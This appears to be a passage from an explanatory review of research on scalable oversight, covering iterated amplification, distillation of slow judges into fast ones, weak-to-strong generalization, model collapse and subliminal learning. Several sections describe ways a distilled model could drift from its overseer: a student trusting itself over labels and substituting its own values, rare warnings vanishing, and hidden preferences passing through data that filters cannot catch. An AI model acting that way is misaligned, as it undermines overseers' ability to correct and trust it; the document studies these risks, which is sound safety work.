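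Distillation failed on mathematics problems that the slow model solved by writing out its reasoning. The researchers suspected that some tasks are too complex for a model that answers immediately, which fits the earlier evidence on what one call can compute. Choosing between two responses may need fewer sequential steps than a multi-step calculation, which could explain why distillation succeeded with the judge. However, some of the tasks had correct answers to check against, and the distillation ran for only one round.

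### What a fast student loses

*Thinking Slow, Fast* (Paliotta, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later made the student faster in a different way, by changing its architecture. The teachers were two small Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Both are transformers, which slow down and use more memory as a text gets longer. The students were built wholly or mostly from Mamba, a design that reads text with a fixed-size memory. Each student trained on 8 billion tokens, in most cases by learning to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token.

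The researchers tested teachers and students on 500 competition and 500 school mathematics problems. A student's single answer was slightly less likely to be right than its teacher's. But the students wrote up to 4.2 times as fast, so they could make many more attempts in the same time. They needed nearly half as much time as their teachers to reach the same chance of solving a problem at least once. Some further training on worked solutions brought the students up to their teachers' level or above it.

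A general test can favor a distilled model that has become worse at a specific skill. When the researchers replaced the mathematics data in the last stage of training with general conversation data, a student's accuracy on competition mathematics fell by more than 10 percentage points, while its score on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge rose by more than 5 points.

This setup differs greatly from predicting an overseer's verdict, because the students still wrote out their reasoning, every problem had a correct answer, and there was only one round of distillation. Paliotta and colleagues also noted that nobody yet knew how to use extra attempts on more subjective tasks, which have no answer key for picking out the good attempt.

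### Reasoning judges and fast judges

Judges that reason before they decide have improved since Yu and colleagues' experiment, so a fast judge now has a higher standard to match. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained models to reason before scoring a response and reports more accurate judgments in several domains, with further gains when the model reasons for longer or several times in parallel. *J1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach judges to reason. It turns judging into a task with a checkable answer, even for ordinary user requests, which have no correct response. This makes training easier, but the judge learns whatever notion of quality the designers built into the check.

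*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) argues that reasoning first can make a judge's verdict more definite than it should be, and that this can do harm. A distilled model would inherit the overly definite verdicts. If an overseer would prefer one transit design in 55 cases out of 100, but X trains on a single recorded verdict, the training target shows a clear preference where the overseer had hardly any. One remedy is to train on the judge's probabilities instead of its final choice. The paper notes that earlier researchers had trained a student model this way but had not compared it with training on written judgments.

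A model that scores directly can still be a good judge. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which combines quick scoring with slow reasoning, reports that in fast mode its 4-billion-parameter model scored 67.0 percent and its 8-billion-parameter model 65.1 percent on *JudgeBench*, a set of comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.8 percent and GPT-4o with a plain judging prompt 50.9 percent. These figures don't measure how faithfully a fast judge would reproduce the verdicts of a particular slow one.

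### Running more than one round

Several recent methods repeat distillation, and the important difference between them is where the teacher comes from. Iterated amplification rebuilds the teacher each round from the latest X.

*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes its training as "distillation and amplification," but it is ordinary distillation, because the teacher is a fixed, stronger outside model, DeepSeek. DeepSeek produced 5 million examples of multi-step tool use. For every correct tool call, the developers added three wrong ones, such as a call with a flight date in the past. They also had DeepSeek criticize the student's failed attempts and trained the student to write the corrected versions. Training on a model's own failures makes sense given the earlier finding that practice on inserted errors carries over poorly to real ones.

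*LoOPSD* (2026) is much closer in form. It searches for a group of layers that improves the model's answers when run more than once. The model with those layers repeated is the slow teacher, and training transfers its guidance to a student that runs each layer only once. The next search starts from that student. This loop is nearly the same as the one in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a Go network, except that *LoOPSD* has an outside measure, a validation test, and stops when the test no longer finds a useful repetition.

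In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, the slow process is to sample several responses from the model and use a small judging model to help select the one that agrees best with the others. Across five models, this raised scores by an average of 3.6 percentage points on one benchmark of instruction-following and 0.28 points on MT-Bench. The researchers then trained the model on the selected responses over several iterations, to avoid running the slow process at every use. The method used no human judges or answer key, which is rare among these experiments. However, the same judging model was used in every round, so any of its quirks would have affected every round in the same direction.

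Two other methods have results for every round. *Ask to Distill* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, with a larger Qwen model as the teacher. In each round, it wrote new practice questions aimed at the student's current weaknesses. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and had the student make new attempts before each round.

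| | Programming, Qwen | Mathematics, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 29.03% | 55.5% |
| Round 1 | 40.53% (+11.50) | 58.6% (+3.1) |
| Round 2 | 40.82% (+0.29) | 61.2% (+2.6) |
| Round 3 | 40.97% (+0.15) | 62.1% (+0.9) |
| Round 4 | Not run | 61.0% (−1.1) |

The Qwen figures are the best result seen in each round, which makes the later rounds look better than they were. Even so, almost all the gain came from the first round. The teacher was the same in every round, and once a student has learned what it can from a fixed teacher, another round adds little. *Ask to Distill* suggests that useful questions also become harder to find.

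The Llama model's score rose for three rounds and then fell by 1.1 points. If the test had 500 questions, chance alone would move a score of 61 percent by about 2 points either way, so this drop is no evidence of decline. The researchers saw no collapse through the fourth round. A measure of how much the model repeated itself fell from 0.678 to 0.346 in two rounds and then stayed level.

Both results measure how often the student was right, not distillation error. A student can become right more often even as its disagreements with its teacher accumulate on one kind of question. Four rounds are also few, since in the earlier example, where hidden errors doubled each round, the total error was still below 1.5 percent after four rounds.

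### An automatic check in every round

The largest gains from repetition came when a strict check filtered the training data. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model wrote programs and then trained only on those that launched cleanly in an automatic test. The researchers ran three rounds and tested the model on 25 tasks from four families that it had not trained on.

At the start, 8.8 percent of the model's programs launched cleanly. The rate rose to 13.7 percent after one round and 42.2 percent after three. The first round therefore brought less than a fifth of the total gain, the reverse of the pattern with the fixed Qwen teacher. When the training was repeated from three random starting points, the rate rose in every round each time.

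In 32 attempts per task, the starting model wrote at least one clean program for 84 percent of tasks. If all tasks had been equally hard, 32 attempts with an 8.8 percent chance of success each would have solved about 95 percent of them. The shortfall came from four tasks that the starting model never solved. The trained model wrote a clean program for all 25 tasks, and on those four the starting model would have needed 25 to 35 attempts to match one attempt by the trained model. This is what distillation is meant to do in the proposal, since the student could do in one attempt what had taken a search.

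The paper's title credits the check, and a small calculation shows why its strictness matters most at the start. Suppose a test accepts every good program and also lets through a share b of the bad ones. If a share p of the programs is good, the share of good programs in the training data is

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

With p at 8.8 percent, only 66 percent of the training data would be good if b were 5 percent, compared with 91 percent if b were 1 percent. Once p reaches 42 percent, 94 percent would be good even with b at 5 percent. A lenient check that seems harmless in a late round could therefore do serious damage in the first.

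In iterated amplification, the overseer is the only check on X's replies. Running a program shows whether it launches, but if an overseer accepts one bad transit comparison in twenty, no second test reveals the errors. The overseer also has the least help in the early rounds, when X's replies are worst.

### Students that outdo their labels

The error calculations assumed that X can at best match its targets. But Möhn's tiny model had already done better than the process that trained it, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues found the same at a far larger scale in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). To study what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a small model in place of the people.

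They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. A large model trained on those labels, mistakes included, and a second copy of the large model trained on correct answers to give a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

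The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. The size of the gain varied a great deal with the task:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on the weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language-understanding tests | About half when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 |
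| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student already knows. A model trained on an enormous amount of text may already be able to tell fairly well whether a sentence is positive or a program works, so the labels only have to indicate which question to answer. The task in the bottom row of the table, predicting which response people prefer, is the closest to distillation because it is a kind of verdict prediction. On that task, the student was hardly more accurate than its labels. The data came from a single proprietary set, so the result may not hold for every kind of human judgment.

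On the language tests, it helped to make a simple change to the loss, adding a term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. When the two models were close in size, the student did slightly worse than with plain training.

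In a chess experiment, a small model labeled data for a slightly larger one, which labeled data for the next, for three steps in all. This improved the final student, which supports the argument that many small gaps between teacher and student are safer than one large gap. Unlike in iterated amplification, each student was a bigger model than its teacher, and no teacher worked with copies of the previous student to improve its labels.

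When a student is more accurate than its labels, its departures from them can be helpful or harmful. If the amplified process is right on 80 percent of questions and X is right on 90 percent, X must disagree with the process on at least 10 percent of questions, and a test that compared the two would count every disagreement as distillation error. Disagreement is welcome on a factual question such as the cost of track repairs. But the question of how much the city should care about later years has no answer apart from the overseer's, so a student that trusts itself over the label replaces the overseer's values with its own. The confidence term is designed to encourage the student to trust itself, and training provides no way to distinguish the two kinds of question.

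### Better labels from several weak supervisors

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, tried to improve the labels before the strong student saw them. They trained a series of small models on easy questions with known answers, and each new model concentrated on the words that the earlier ones had got wrong. The group then labeled hard questions by a weighted vote. If a model's error rate is ε and the original small model's error rate is ε₀, its weight in the vote is

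log((1 − ε) / ε) − log((1 − ε₀) / ε₀)

The weight is positive only if the new model is better than the original, and training stops adding models once a new one is no better. If ε₀ is 40 percent and ε is 30 percent, for example, the weight is 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44.

Each model works on its predecessors' mistakes, so the group should share fewer mistakes than identical copies of X would. Shared mistakes were the weakness of voting in the earlier experiments.

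The gains were modest, and less of them reached the student as the test questions moved further from the training questions:

| Test questions | Largest gain for the small models | Largest gain for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 4% | 3.2% |
| Harder, from the same dataset | 4.34% | 2.42% |
| Harder, from a different dataset | 6% | 2.28% |

These are the best results in each setting and may come from different runs, so comparisons across a row are rough. The setup is a fair model of an overseer who can check small questions but must rely on X for large ones. It requires correct answers to the easy questions, which are available for interest payments but harder to get for matters of taste.

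### How rare cases disappear

Repeated training on a model's own output can also reduce fidelity. In "model collapse," successive generations of models train on text from earlier ones and get worse, usually losing rare cases first.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one verdict in 1,000 contains a particular warning, such as that a plan would cut off a hospital. X trains on 3,000 verdicts and learns to give the warning exactly as often as it appears in them. Each verdict in the next batch of 3,000 contains the warning with that same probability, and X then trains on that batch. The batches average three warnings each, but some will have fewer and a few will have none. Once a batch has none, X stops giving the warning, and it doesn't appear in any later batch.

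| Rounds | Chance that the warning has vanished, 3,000 verdicts per round | Chance that it has vanished, 30,000 verdicts per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 15% | Almost 0 |
| 5 | 39% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |

In the remaining 40 percent of cases, the warning has become more common after ten rounds, at about 2.5 in 1,000. The average rate over many training runs would still be one in 1,000, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

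Iterated amplification has some protection because the overseer takes part in every round and may raise the warning without prompting from X. The protection is weaker where the model H' stands in for the overseer, since H' can lose the warning in the same way. One could also keep the first round's human verdicts in the training data permanently. Wu and colleagues trained on all their past data. However, keeping old verdicts also means keeping old mistakes, which the 2018 procedure avoided by discarding its training pairs.

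The choice of loss can speed up the disappearance. Paliotta and colleagues found that one version of the KL divergence gave better results for their hybrid models. Let T(a) be the teacher's probability for an answer and S(a) the student's. The usual version and theirs are

forward: sum of T(a) × log(T(a) / S(a))

reverse: sum of S(a) × log(S(a) / T(a))

Suppose the amplified process approves a plan in 99 percent of runs and gives the hospital warning in 1 percent, and X learns always to approve. The forward KL divergence is infinite, because X assigns zero probability to the warning. The reverse KL divergence is log(1 / 0.99), or about 0.01, so training would do little to correct the omission. Copying only the teacher's most likely answers helps on mathematics problems. It would also remove a harmful plan that the process recommends once in a hundred runs, but it would just as readily remove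 a correct verdict that is equally rare.

Information can get lost even when no model is being trained. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated English documents into one or more other languages, such as French, Thai or Chinese, and back, which distorted what the documents said. Something similar could happen inside a single amplified verdict if a fact about the hospital has to pass through several layers of subanswers before it reaches the overseer.

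### How unnoticed traits are passed on

A student can also acquire unwanted traits from its teacher through data that seems unrelated to those traits, which is called "subliminal learning". Filtering the data for signs of the traits doesn't help, because a reader would find none.

A short calculation shows how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same model. Let θ be the weights they share, meaning the numbers that training adjusts. The teacher has taken one small training step Δ, in the direction that most quickly gives it some trait, so its weights are θ + Δ. Let J record how much each output on the training questions changes when each weight changes. Then, approximately,

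difference between the teacher's answers and the original model's = JΔ

step that moves the student towards the teacher's answers = a positive number × JᵀJΔ

overlap between the student's step and Δ = the same number × |JΔ|²

The last quantity is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. Whatever the questions are about, learning to match the teacher's answers moves the student towards the trait, unless the trait made no difference to those answers, in which case the student stays where it was. When the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's, and the argument fails.

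The calculation covers one small step, and real training takes many larger ones, so it does not show how strong the effect would be in practice. But conditions in iterated amplification favor the effect. Each new X normally starts from the previous one's weights, and in the 2018 procedure copies of X supplied the replies behind almost all the training answers. If X had acquired a slight preference for one construction company, answers about interest rates and waiting times might carry that preference into the next round even if an overseer deleted every verdict that named the company. Starting each round from a separately trained model would remove this route, but X would then have to relearn from the verdicts whatever it had learned in earlier rounds.
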